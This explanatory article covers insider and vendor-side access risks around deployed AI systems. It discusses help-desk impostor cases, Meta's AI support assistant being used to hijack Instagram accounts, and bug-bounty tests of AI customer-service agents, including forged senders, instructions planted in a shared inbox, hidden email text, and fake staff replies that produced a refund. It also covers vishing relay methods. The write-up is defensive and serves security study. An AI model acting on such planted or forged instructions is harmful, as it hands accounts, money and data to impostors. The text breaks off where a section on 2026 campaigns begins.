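# Insider and vendor-side access risks in AI deployment supply chains

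## Who holds access to a deployed AI system

Insider and vendor-side access risks concern the people and companies that an organisation has deliberately let into its systems. They matter for AI because hardly any company that offers an AI assistant runs all of it. The company rents computers from one supplier, buys the model's answers from another, and pays others to record errors, label data, answer support tickets and sign its employees in. Each supplier needs some access to do its job. An attacker who deceives, bribes, threatens or impersonates somebody at a supplier can use that access without attacking the company's own defences.

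A vendor-side path is a way into an organisation's systems through access held by an outside supplier or its staff. An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access who misuses it willingly, under pressure or after being deceived. Both ideas predate AI. The usual example of a vendor-side path is still the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, which Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* traces to the firm that maintained its heating and air conditioning.

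Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that intruders who once sought higher privileges, or a route deeper into a network, now also try to control a model's output. They may slow the model down, make it less accurate or bury its operators in false alarms. Suppliers already have the access needed to attack the software around a model, which Smith and Ingram say is often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that fill the academic literature.

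### From the user's question to the model's answer

A hypothetical insurer has an assistant on its website that answers questions about claims. Some people can use the model by sending it prompts at the insurer's expense. Some can read prompts and outputs, including policyholders' medical and financial details. Others can alter the system by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user input), redirecting requests to a different model, editing code or covertly adding to the training data. A few can copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and then run it anywhere. These kinds of access do not form a hierarchy, since a labelling contractor may shape the training data without ever seeing a live conversation.

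A policyholder's question first passes through a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that relays web traffic through machines near the user. The network usually decrypts traffic to filter it, so it can read the text. The question then goes to a gateway, a program that collects all the insurer's AI requests, attaches the secret key used to bill them and picks the model that receives them. Although the gateway is a small component, it has access to both the keys and the prompts.

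Gateways have suppliers too. Cloudflare (2025) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as suppliers for its AI Gateway, and the computing firms CoreWeave and Nebius for Workers AI, its service for running models. OpenAI (2026) in turn lists Cloudflare as a supplier, so the two companies supply each other.

Whoever runs the model also has access to it. That may be the developer, whose staff can change the weights, or an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for customers. An inference provider reads the prompts and holds a copy of every model it serves. There is little to steal in a model whose weights are already public, but more in a version that the insurer has trained further on its own claims. Providers also often compress models to run them cheaply, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which the compression itself triggered hidden behaviour.

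One product may use several such companies. *Subprocessors* (2026), published by the automation firm Zapier, lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as AI providers, along with Fireworks AI, an inference provider that has had a breach. The set of companies can also change while the customer's product stays the same. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that since June 2026 OpenAI's own infrastructure can handle some Microsoft 365 Copilot requests, though Microsoft's machines remain the default.

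The cloud host owns the computers on which the AI system runs. OpenAI names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as hosts, and Anthropic's help page *Where are your servers located* also describes several cloud providers. A machine needs a model's weights to run it, so every host that runs the model has a copy on its hardware. Encryption and internal rules limit what the host's administrators can reach. For one of its hosting services, Google states that the supplier staff who manage the environment do not require access to customer data, but a customer would still want to know whether the staff's accounts permit it.

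Logging and monitoring tools record the exchange so that engineers can find faults. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025), which covers a single AI product, has only five entries, including the monitoring company Datadog. A logging tool normally cannot change anything, but it may hold months of conversations and sometimes keys that a poorly written program included in an error message.

### Suppliers away from the main route

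Other suppliers have only occasional access to the assistant, and their access more clearly belongs to people. OpenAI uses two outsourcers, companies whose own employees do support, labelling or other work for clients. TaskUs, working from the Philippines, and Accenture, working from the United States, Canada and the Philippines, both handle customer support and review content that may break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says support staff see only what a customer chooses to share in a case, and reviewers see samples of content that its models have flagged. Google's human transcribers hear a customer's recordings only if the customer opts in. These limits matter, though a customer who needs help may share a great deal.

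Evaluation contractors test models, sometimes before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further), and how many can reach its weights. It also recommends separately counting those who can use versions with reduced safety filters, which testers need for some of their work. So an evaluator who cannot alter anything may still have access that an attacker would pay well for.

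The help desk is the staff or software that restores access for people who are locked out. An agent there who can reset an engineer's sign-in can, in effect, give someone else that engineer's access, though the agent may never open the assistant. The companies that run the sign-in itself, such as Okta and WorkOS on OpenAI's list, can do the same.

The table gives typical arrangements; contracts and settings vary.

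| Holder | Use the model | Read prompts and outputs | Alter the system | Copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes | Yes, within contract and retention terms | Yes, weights included | Yes |
| Cloud host | Possible for administrators | Possible, unless encryption prevents it | Possible for administrators | Where it runs the model |
| Inference provider | Yes | Yes | Model version, settings | For models it serves |
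| Gateway | Yes, with stored keys | Yes | Routing, sometimes the system prompt | No |
| Logging tool | Only if keys leak into logs | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation contractor | Yes | Its own tests | If it may fine-tune | Rarely |
| Data contractor | Sometimes | Samples | Through training data | No |
| Support outsourcer | Rarely | Shared cases, flagged samples | Sometimes account settings | No |
| Help desk or sign-in company | Through accounts it can reset | Same | Same | Same |

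OpenAI lists nineteen outside companies as "sub-processors", firms that handle customers' data on its behalf. A few of them are involved only if the customer chooses them. Such lists exist for data protection. A contractor that writes training examples or tests an unreleased model may handle no customer data, in which case it need not be listed.

### How a supplier proves who it is

A computer verifies a person's identity by checking something that the person presents. The simplest is a password, which works for anyone who learns it. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) also requires a second proof, such as a code or a device. A fake sign-in page can collect a code and use it on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents this by using a passkey or security key tied cryptographically to the real site, so the fake page collects nothing it can reuse.

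With single sign-on, an employee signs in once with an identity company, and many other applications accept that sign-in. The employer can require MFA and cut off people who leave in one place, but each account is also more valuable to an intruder because it opens many applications.

After a user signs in, the site gives the browser a session token, data that keeps the user signed in and works for whoever holds it until it expires or the site revokes it. A thief with a fresh token usually needs neither the password nor the second proof, because the user has already supplied both. Programs can't complete a sign-in that requires a code from a phone, so they use an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service, such as an AI model, on an account's behalf. With an OAuth grant, a user or company permits one application to act in another without sharing a password. The application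 then keeps its own token. Keys and grants often last for months and are used with no one present to notice an odd request.

Account recovery restores access for someone who has lost a password or MFA device. Because that person can't provide the usual proof of identity, recovery tends to rely on weaker evidence or on the judgement of whoever answers the phone. Clorox alleges in a lawsuit that the help desk run by its outsourcer, Cognizant, gave an impostor access in this way, which Cognizant disputes.

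All these checks compare a credential with a record. If they match, the service grants access and logs the activity under the vendor's name, regardless of who is using the credential. Misuse of a vendor's account is harder to detect because vendors' normal work already includes unusual activity, such as connecting from other countries, working at night, and sometimes downloading in bulk.

Drift, an application from Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In 2025, attackers obtained the tokens. They then took customer data directly from Salesforce, as Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) describes. Their requests used the credentials of an application that the customers had approved.

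### Insiders, and outsiders who look like them

A deceived insider means well, like a support agent who believes a dishonest caller and resets the account. A bribed insider knowingly sells access. A coerced insider acts under threat, perhaps to a relative. A planted insider took the job to misuse it, sometimes under a false name. An outsider who uses stolen credentials is not an insider, although the log entry may look the same.

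Which defences can work depends on how an attacker gets access. A passkey stops many outsiders who hold a stolen password, but not a bribed agent who signs in with their own passkey. Training can help staff whom a caller is trying to fool, but it doesn't stop someone planted on the staff. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether staff who think someone is targeting them have a confidential way to say so. This is almost the only measure here aimed at staff who are being coerced.

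They also note that insiders may work with outsiders, including foreign intelligence services, and that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against insiders that capable.

Malicious insiders account for a small share of recorded breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 3% of breaches to "privilege misuse", its category for malicious insiders. It reports a "human element" in 62%, but Verizon has excluded malicious insiders from that measure since 2024. The 3% is probably too low, by an amount that is hard to estimate, because the data omit planted insiders who are never caught and may record a bribed contractor's breach as a stolen password.

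### Why the number of vendors matters, and why it is not enough

Suppose each of *n* vendors has a probability *p* of a compromise in a given year, and that one vendor's trouble has no bearing on another's. The chance that a particular vendor escapes is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a client has 20 vendors, about as many as OpenAI lists, and each has an assumed 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With 50 vendors it is about 64%. Halving the number of vendors from 20 to 10 lowers the chance to about 18%, and so does keeping all 20 and halving the risk at each. If one of the 20 has a 20% chance and the rest stay at 2%, the total is about 46%. The 2% is illustrative, and a compromised vendor does not necessarily mean a compromised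 client, since the intruder still has to find and use the right access.

AI vendors that share a supplier do not have independent risks, because a failure at that supplier can affect all of them. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a third-party copy of Anthropic's list, includes Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare, WorkOS and the support-software company Intercom. All six are also on OpenAI's subprocessor list.

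In the extreme case, all 20 vendors depend on one sign-in company and are compromised only when it is, with a probability of 2% a year. The chance of at least one compromise drops from 33% to 2%, but any compromise affects all 20 vendors, so the expected number of compromised vendors is still 0.4 a year. Real supply chains lie somewhere between this case and full independence. The calculation can also understate the risk, because an estimate of *p* based only on a vendor's own security leaves out the vendor's suppliers.

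The risk a vendor poses depends on how likely it is to be breached, how many clients it can access, and how much that access allows at each. A vendor with a 1% annual chance of a breach and access to 100 clients exposes one client a year on average, twenty times as many as a vendor with a 5% chance and a single client. Data from the investigations firm Kroll are consistent with this. *Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports Kroll's finding that a third-party breach affected 69% of data breach victims over the past year, with attacks on technology companies the most common cause. Kroll's *7 out of 10 Individuals Hit by Data Breaches Via Third Party* (2026) specifies that these victims are individuals, so one breach at a large supplier can greatly affect the percentage.

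### What Verizon's third-party figure counts

The best-known figure is the share of breaches involving a third party, which was 48% in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, and the incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, according to its web page. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to somebody unauthorised. The third-party share was 15% in the 2024 edition and 30% in the 2025 edition, though some of the rise may come from changes in who contributes data, a bias Verizon warned about in 2024. The share also varies by industry, from 32% in healthcare to 68% in retail.

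The 48% covers much more than breaches in which somebody misused a supplier's access. When Verizon introduced the measure in 2024, it counted breaches that came in through a business partner, breaches at a company that held the victim's data, malicious updates from a hijacked software maker, and attacks on flaws in software that the victim had bought. Verizon called this last category the controversial part.

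The 2026 edition keeps the broad approach. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists the three kinds of case the edition covers: a vendor whose product the victim runs, one that hosts the victim's data, and one with a connection into the victim's systems. Munera (2026) points out in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the Drift thefts belong to both the second and third kinds.

A third-party breach does not require fooling a vendor's employee or stealing a vendor's password. SC Media reports a recent case at the FBI in which a contractor failed to install a critical patch for Oracle's PeopleSoft software, and intruders used the flaw to reach data on thousands of FBI employees. In the 2026 data, 31% of all breaches began with an exploited flaw, so such flaws probably account for a good part of the 48%, though the public summary does not give the exact share.

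Verizon's full report, as quoted by TechTarget, attributes many third-party incidents to ordinary access failures: missing MFA, credentials not replaced in time, and accounts with more permissions than their work required. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed missing or badly configured MFA on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and wrong permissions, resolving half of the findings took almost eight months.

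## Help desks that give accounts to impostors

Better MFA would close many of the gaps that Verizon counted, but an impostor can still bypass it through account recovery. For example, the help desk might remove a user's passkey and let the caller enrol another.

Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical insurer can edit the claims assistant's system prompt and signs in with a passkey on her phone. An impostor rings the service desk, gives her name and reports a lost phone. The service desk agent should check that the caller is the engineer, using the evidence the insurer prescribes. If the agent accepts the impostor's evidence or never asks for any, the agent resets the password, reads out a temporary one and removes the old passkey. The impostor then signs in and enrols their own phone. The sign-in system now treats that phone as the engineer's, so later checks will identify the impostor as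 her even if they work correctly.

If the engineer's account lacks the access the impostor wants, the impostor can use it to search the staff directory for a colleague with more access, then call the help desk again under that colleague's name. Attackers can take over an account through either sign-in or recovery, so it is only as secure as the weaker of the two. If a company strengthens only sign-in, attackers have more reason to call the help desk.

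### The calls to Clorox's service desk

The best-documented example comes from a lawsuit, so most of it is one side's account. Cognizant ran the service desk for Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household goods, from 2013. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court over an August 2023 intrusion. The 19-page complaint is partly redacted but quotes recordings of the help-desk calls. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* follows the complaint closely.

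Clorox says its basic rule was that agents must never reset a credential without first authenticating the person who asked. From January 2023, agents had to send callers to MyID, a tool that let employees verify their identity and reset their own passwords. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports that if MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the employee's MyID username and manager's name. After any reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox's service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week to go over the rules. According to CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures*, Clorox also cites internal Cognizant notes that marked the agents as "educated" on the new procedure in February 2023.

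The complaint alleges that on 11 August 2023 a caller asked the desk to reset an employee's password for Okta, a sign-in service. The agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller answered, and the agent offered to provide one. The agent then reset both the Okta and network passwords without asking for proof of identity. BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack* adds that the password the agent gave out began with "Welcome", which suggests a stock pattern.

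The caller next said that Microsoft MFA wasn't working either, and the agent reset that too. Clorox argues that this request should have been a red flag. The argument is fair, because someone who has lost two passwords and a second factor at once has no more proof of identity than a stranger.

In the second call, an agent reset the Microsoft MFA again, and in the third, an agent reset the Okta credentials again. An agent also changed the phone number that received the employee's sign-in codes by text. That change probably helped the intruder more than any single reset, because the intruder would receive later codes without calling the desk again.

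The intruder used the first account to gather information about Clorox and pick out a second employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox says the intruder obtained new Okta and Microsoft MFA for that employee's account in two more calls, again without verification. The second account had privileged access. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* reports that, according to the complaint, the intruders then raised their privileges, secured a lasting foothold and began to move to other machines.

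According to the complaint, the agents never sent the emails that Clorox required after a reset, one to the employee and one to the employee's manager. The intruder may already have controlled the employee's mailbox, but the email to the manager would have reached someone the intruder didn't control. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. A manager puzzled by the email could have shortened that time, though by an unknown amount.

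Published accounts of the complaint differ on some details. The Record places the calls about the first employee on a single day and notes that Clorox never confirms whether it dealt with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). CPO Magazine counts three calls over two days and says the intruders deployed ransomware. Several outlets attribute the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers known for deceiving help desks, but SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* describes that link as unconfirmed.

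To contain the intrusion, Clorox took its systems offline, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand. It could not fill orders fast enough, and shops ran short of its products. Its sales volume fell 6% in the following six months. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, with lost business making up most of the rest. Its net loss is smaller because insurers had paid it $100 million. Carrier Management (2025), which carried Reuters' report, says Clorox also accuses Cognizant's staff of hampering the clean-up in the days after the calls by failing to deactivate certain accounts and restore data properly.

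Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also calls Clorox's internal security system "inept". The companies are partly arguing about different questions, with Clorox asking why the agents handed over the accounts and Cognizant asking why two accounts were enough to stop a company of that size. A defender can reasonably ask both, whatever the court decides about who should pay.

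Maxie Reynolds, a specialist in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that judging it fairly requires the full transcripts. She said that if the caller really only had to ask, she would call it negligence, not social engineering. She also warned against concluding that the hackers lacked skill, since they had simply tried what usually works.

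### When the impostor knows the answers

Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the Co-op, a member-owned British retailer, described an attack on the company to MPs in July 2025 in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). An impostor posed as a member of staff, correctly answered several security questions and got that person's account reset. The intruder began to misuse the account about an hour later, on the evening of Friday 25 April. Elsey did not say whether the Co-op or an outsourcer ran the help desk, so the case is evidence about the security questions but not about outsourcing.

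The Co-op's monitoring raised an alert within minutes and automatically restricted the account, and by Sunday staff had closed off remote access to the network. But the intruders still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Computer Weekly reports that this affected all 6.5 million members. The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to connect to a site the attackers controlled, a usual step before ransomware arrives. The Co-op cut all communication from that part of its network, rebuilt about 40 important machines and restored service after around 14 days. No ransomware ran, and the Co-op says it paid nothing and never spoke to the attackers.

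Clorox says the agents had an identity check and did not perform it, whereas at the Co-op somebody performed the check and the impostor passed, so the two failures need different fixes. Auditing recorded calls might have exposed the agents Clorox describes, as might software that refuses a reset until the agent enters a result from the identity check. Neither would have helped the Co-op, because a more diligent agent would have asked the same questions and heard the same correct answers. The Co-op needed evidence of identity that an impostor could not learn, but stronger evidence would do little for a desk where agents can skip the check altogether.

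Clorox's fallback check was not strong either. Many colleagues know the name of an employee's manager, and a username is rarely secret. If the agents had asked for both, the first call might have failed. But before the calls about the second employee, the intruder had been inside the network collecting information and might have found both answers there.

Repeated calls affect the two kinds of failure differently. Let *q* be the chance that an impostor already has the right answers, and *s* the chance that an agent skips the questions on any given call. The impostor fails only by lacking the answers and meeting an agent who asks every time. The chance of at least one success in *n* calls is therefore

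1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)^*n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 10% and *s* is 5%. An impostor then has a 14.5% chance of succeeding on one call, about 30% within five calls and about 68% within twenty. If agents never skip the questions, the chance stays at 10% however many times the impostor calls. So occasional lapses that look tolerable in an audit of single calls can be a serious weakness against someone who keeps calling.

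The formula assumes that agents lapse independently and that nobody notices repeated requests. A help desk can set rules to catch the repetition. In the Clorox case, according to the complaint, agents reset the same person's Microsoft MFA twice in one day. A rule that sent the second request to a supervisor would have stopped or at least slowed the calls.

### Why helpful staff are exposed

Support desks commonly judge agents by call length and caller satisfaction. Both measures are sensible for genuine callers, who are nearly all of them. If one reset request in 10,000 comes from an impostor and an agent handles 20 resets a day, the agent will meet an impostor about once every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. Identity questions, however, lengthen all 20 calls every day and irritate some callers, who may be senior and in a hurry.

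Employees who are locked out also complain to the agent at once, while the agent may never learn that a password went to an impostor. An agent who gradually stops asking callers for proof of identity will therefore look better on the scorecard, probably for years.

This argument is based on incentives and is not a finding about Cognizant's agents, whose performance targets are not part of the public case. It does fit a detail in the transcripts that CPO Magazine reports, which is that the agent offered to stay on the line while the caller tried the temporary password, as a helpful agent would for a real employee.

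Outsourcing can weaken the incentive to check callers' identities, because the outsourcer spends staff time on longer calls while much of the loss from a bad reset falls on the client, unless a contract or a court shifts it back. A client that pays by the ticket and scores the outsourcer on speed may be rewarding it for skipping checks that the client's written procedure requires. The client could instead score a refused reset as a good call whenever the caller failed the check, and protect the agent if the caller turns out to be a real executive who is angry about the refusal.

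### Meta's automated help desk

Automation seems to remove some of these pressures, such as the need to clear a queue before a shift ends and the fear of losing a job after an executive's threat. Meta promoted its AI support in March 2026 partly as a safety measure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* quotes Meta's claim that the system could prevent an account takeover by detecting a combination of changes, such as a new location, a new password and an edited profile, that might each look harmless to a human reviewer.

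At the end of May, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that they briefly put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Instructions were circulating on Telegram, along with a video that appeared to show an attacker asking the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The system sent that address a one-time code, which allowed a password reset. The attacker also seems to have used a connection that appeared to be near the owner's home town, which would have weakened any location check. The hackers boasted of taking short account names with a resale value above half a million dollars.

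Meta gave its explanation in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. The assistant was part of a recovery system named High Touch Support, which let locked-out users ask for a reset link by email. The system should have compared the address the person supplied with the one on the account and rejected a mismatch, but it sent the link anyway. Meta blamed "a bug in a separate code path" and maintained that the support tool itself had worked as intended.

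Meta said the attackers could sign in after a reset only if the account's owner had not turned on MFA, and the hackers themselves said the method failed against accounts with MFA. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of MFA Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. At Clorox, text-message codes did not help the first employee, because the agents could change the number that received them. Meta's assistant could reset a password but apparently could not change the second factor, so accounts with MFA stayed protected even when its identity check failed.

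Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the misuse and cancelled all outstanding reset links issued through the faulty path. It required a security check on potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix how the tool compared email addresses before relaunching it, and to review similar recovery procedures across its other services.

The letter to Nebraska covered only 37 users, but Meta reported a total of 20,225 people to Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The Maine entry dates the breach from 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so attackers may have been able to exploit the fault for about six weeks before Meta found it. Meta called the Nebraska count an upper bound because some of those resets may have come from the real owners, and the same presumably applies to the total.

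Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, argued that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot with the power to run the entire account recovery process in one go. He thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions to a model inside material that it reads. The attackers made a plain request, and no other part of the system blocked it. Meta's account is compatible with Willison's on this point, although Meta blames the code around the assistant and Willison blames the decision to give the assistant so much power.

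### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a helper a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less, without noticing the difference. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the computer's billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, but not whether the user was.

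A help desk is a deputy of this kind. When an agent resets a password, the sign-in system carries out the command because the agent is authorised. Only the agent considers whether the caller is entitled to the reset. Meta's assistant was in the same position. It had authority to start resets for a vast number of accounts, and a stranger told it which one to reset.

The usual remedy is to check whether the person making each request has the right to make it. If a signed-in customer asks an assistant for a bill, the assistant can send the request with that customer's session, and the billing system will show only that customer's bills. Account recovery is harder because someone who is locked out has no session to send. The account system has to rely on something the owner recorded before being locked out, such as an email address, and it must not let the person asking replace that record in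 the same conversation.

The harm an impostor can do by deceiving an assistant depends on the design of the account-reset tool. If the assistant chooses both which account to reset and where to send the reset link, a stranger who fully persuades it will receive the link. A safer tool lets the assistant choose only the account, and the account system sends the link to the address already on file. The same deception then results in the owner receiving an unexpected email.

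A developer might instead instruct the model to check for signs of fraud, or train it on examples. This may well reduce mistakes, but the model's only evidence is what the person types and perhaps where the connection seems to come from, and an impostor controls both. Attackers can also easily try again. If a model wrongly approves one fraudulent request in a thousand, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts don't help against a program that compares two email addresses, because it returns the same result every time.

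So rigid a rule locks out impostors, but also owners who have lost their old email address as well. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, and Meta introduced the assistant to deal with that frustration. These owners need a slower procedure that requires better evidence than a persuasive chat message, even a true one. The controls discussed later cover this.

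According to Meta, the address comparison was supposed to happen outside the model, which is the right place for it, but attackers got through because one path to the reset function lacked a working version of the check. The safest place for the check is therefore inside the reset function itself, so that every request goes through it, whether it comes from the chat assistant, the website or a human agent.

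### Tests of AI customer-service agents

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, looked for faults similar to Meta's at other companies. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends without using an automated scanner. He presented his results at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), published in September, reports them in writing.

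The bounties are good evidence that companies took the flaws seriously. They don't give a failure rate, because the published account omits how many assistants passed his tests. The work is best read as a list of what can go wrong.

Many of the faults came from treating text as proof of identity. Some assistants accept requests by email and identify the customer by the sender's address, which an attacker can forge. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found assistants that acted on such messages, and in some cases the tester could also get a copy of the reply, which contained the customer's confidential data. If the assistant can edit a profile or move money, a forged address may be enough to make it do so.

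Stricter email checks did not always solve the problem. The write-up describes messages in which the email authentication program checks one address while the assistant acts on another. The sender passes the check using his own address, and the assistant then opens the victim's account. In a related case, the assistant copied a tester's email address into a request to the company's own systems, which read part of it as a second address and returned another customer's profile. Each component followed its own rules, but the rules differed, and a company that tests its components separately could easily miss the flaw.

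An email from the customer's own mailbox may not reflect what the customer wants. Automatic out-of-office replies often repeat the subject line of the message that triggered them. An attacker could put a request in that subject line and have the automatic reply carry it to the assistant from the customer's real address, while the customer is away and unaware. Strong sender authentication would accept the message because the customer's mailbox did send it. For anything important, the company therefore needs to confirm the specific action as well as the sender.

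De Ceukelaire also tested assistants that asked for a one-time code before changing account details. One limited the number of guesses, but he found a way to make it restart the count for the same account. Even where the chat enforced its limit properly, the company's automated phone line might not. In one documented case, a tester took over an account by guessing the last four digits of the owner's Social Security number. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so three guesses in total give an attacker a 0.03% chance, but an attacker who gets three guesses per call and can call without limit will eventually succeed. Companies should count failed attempts per account, with one limit covering chat, email and phone.

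Other faults affected people outside the conversation. Many chatbots will email a transcript to the user, and De Ceukelaire got one to send a phishing message to a target from the company's real support address. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, usefully distinguishes what a chatbot may say from what it may do. A bot with no prompt injection problem can still cause harm if it acts without checking who made the request. Heaton advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and to treat each as a separate risk. Heaton works for an advisory firm that sells such reviews.

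The shared support inbox is a particular worry for companies with many vendors, because it often receives password resets and verification codes from outside services where the company has accounts. If an AI assistant reads everything that arrives and remembers earlier instructions, an attacker may be able to plant an instruction in one message that makes it pass on a code from a later one. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire use the company's social media account as their example, but they expect the method to work wherever an assistant has similar access to the inbox. A company's account with an AI provider would be exposed in the same way if it were registered to the support address, through no fault of the provider.

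Companies often respond to such worries by putting a person between the assistant and any sensitive action. De Ceukelaire's tests suggest that this works only if the person reads the same text that the assistant processes. An email can contain one version for display and another in plain text, so the employee may see an ordinary request while the assistant processes a different one. Assistants can also present unreliable material as official. In one test, the assistant's search system had indexed a company forum comment containing a false discount, and the employee's screen showed the discount as a fact from the company's own documents.

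In another example, the tester wrote an email containing a fake earlier reply from the company's support staff. The employees' console displayed the fake reply as a real message from a colleague, and the assistant mistook it for internal approval, which led to a $4,200 refund. The assistant could have avoided the mistake by checking for the approval in a record that only staff can write to.

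## Callers who pose as IT support

An impostor can also call an employee and claim to be from the help desk. Support agents have a procedure for verifying callers, but most employees have none for verifying someone who claims to be from IT. Suppose an analyst at the hypothetical insurer reviews the claims assistant's logged conversations and signs in with a password and a code from an app. An impostor who gets into her account can read policyholders' medical details and, through single sign-on, try to open every other application she uses.

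### Why employees believe the caller

Calls from IT are normal, and impostors pick subjects that the employee may already have heard about. Microsoft now lets administrators prompt users to register passkeys as they sign in. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Fake Microsoft Entra Passkey Enrollment to Gain Microsoft 365 Access* (2026) reports that callers were using passkey registration as a pretext at about the time this feature arrived. An analyst whose employer has just announced passkeys could easily mistake such a call for a follow-up to the announcement.

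Posing as IT also gives the caller authority. Support staff routinely ask people to open a page, sign in and approve a prompt, so a harmful request looks like an ordinary one. Other roles work too. Arete's *Helix Extortion Group Debuts in SharePoint Data Theft Attacks* describes callers who often pose as the target's manager, and Infobae's *Un grupo de extorsión llama por teléfono a empleados* (2026) describes urgent requests to visit a page about legal or compliance matters. Urgency discourages people from hanging up and calling back on a number from the company directory, which would expose the caller.

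Caller ID is a poor way to verify a caller, because callers can fake the number. According to Help Net Security's *Okta users under attack* (2026), attackers look up the number a company gives its staff for IT support and make their call appear to come from it, so an employee who checks the number will find that it matches. Google Cloud adds that callers often ring personal mobile phones, which bypasses the company's security tools.

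### How a relay page defeats a second proof

In relay phishing, the attacker signs in to the real service using the details a victim enters on a fake page. The caller sends the analyst to a copy of the insurer's sign-in page. She enters her username and password, and the attacker enters them on the real page within seconds. The real service requires a code as a second proof, so the attacker makes the copy request one too, then enters the analyst's code on the real page. The service has now received a correct password and code, so it issues a session token to the browser that supplied them, which is the attacker's. The analyst sees a message that the check succeeded.

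In some versions, software relays all traffic between the victim and the real service and copies the token as it passes. In others, people do the work by hand. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes Work Panel, a console built for sale to many calling crews. Okta obtained the console from an undisclosed source. While a caller keeps the victim talking, a manager watches passwords and codes arrive and moves the victim on to the next fake page (iTnews, *Okta details 'Work Panel', a turnkey SaaS platform for vishing crews*).

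A one-time code can't stop these callers because it proves only that somebody with access to the phone produced it recently, not which page the user typed it into. A push approval, a prompt that the user accepts on her phone, shows that she agreed to a sign-in but not that the sign-in is her own. Some companies add number matching, which makes the user pick or enter on the phone a number shown on the sign-in screen. This helps against an attacker who sends prompts blindly and hopes for a careless tap, but a caller can tell the victim which number to use.

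Passkeys and security keys resist the relay, but attackers have found a use for passkeys as well. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that has been active since April 2026. The caller tells the employee to register a passkey, and fake pages collect her password and code. The attacker then registers their own passkey on her account, while she believes she has made it safer. The attacker gets in through an older sign-in method that the account still accepts, without breaking the passkey system itself. Changing the password afterwards is not enough, because the attacker's passkey works until somebody removes it.

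### The campaigns of 2026

Security companies each use their own names for attacker groups, so the same callers may appear under several names. Many of the groups have ties to the Com, which the FBI describes as an international, largely English-speaking network of thousands of mostly young cybercriminals.

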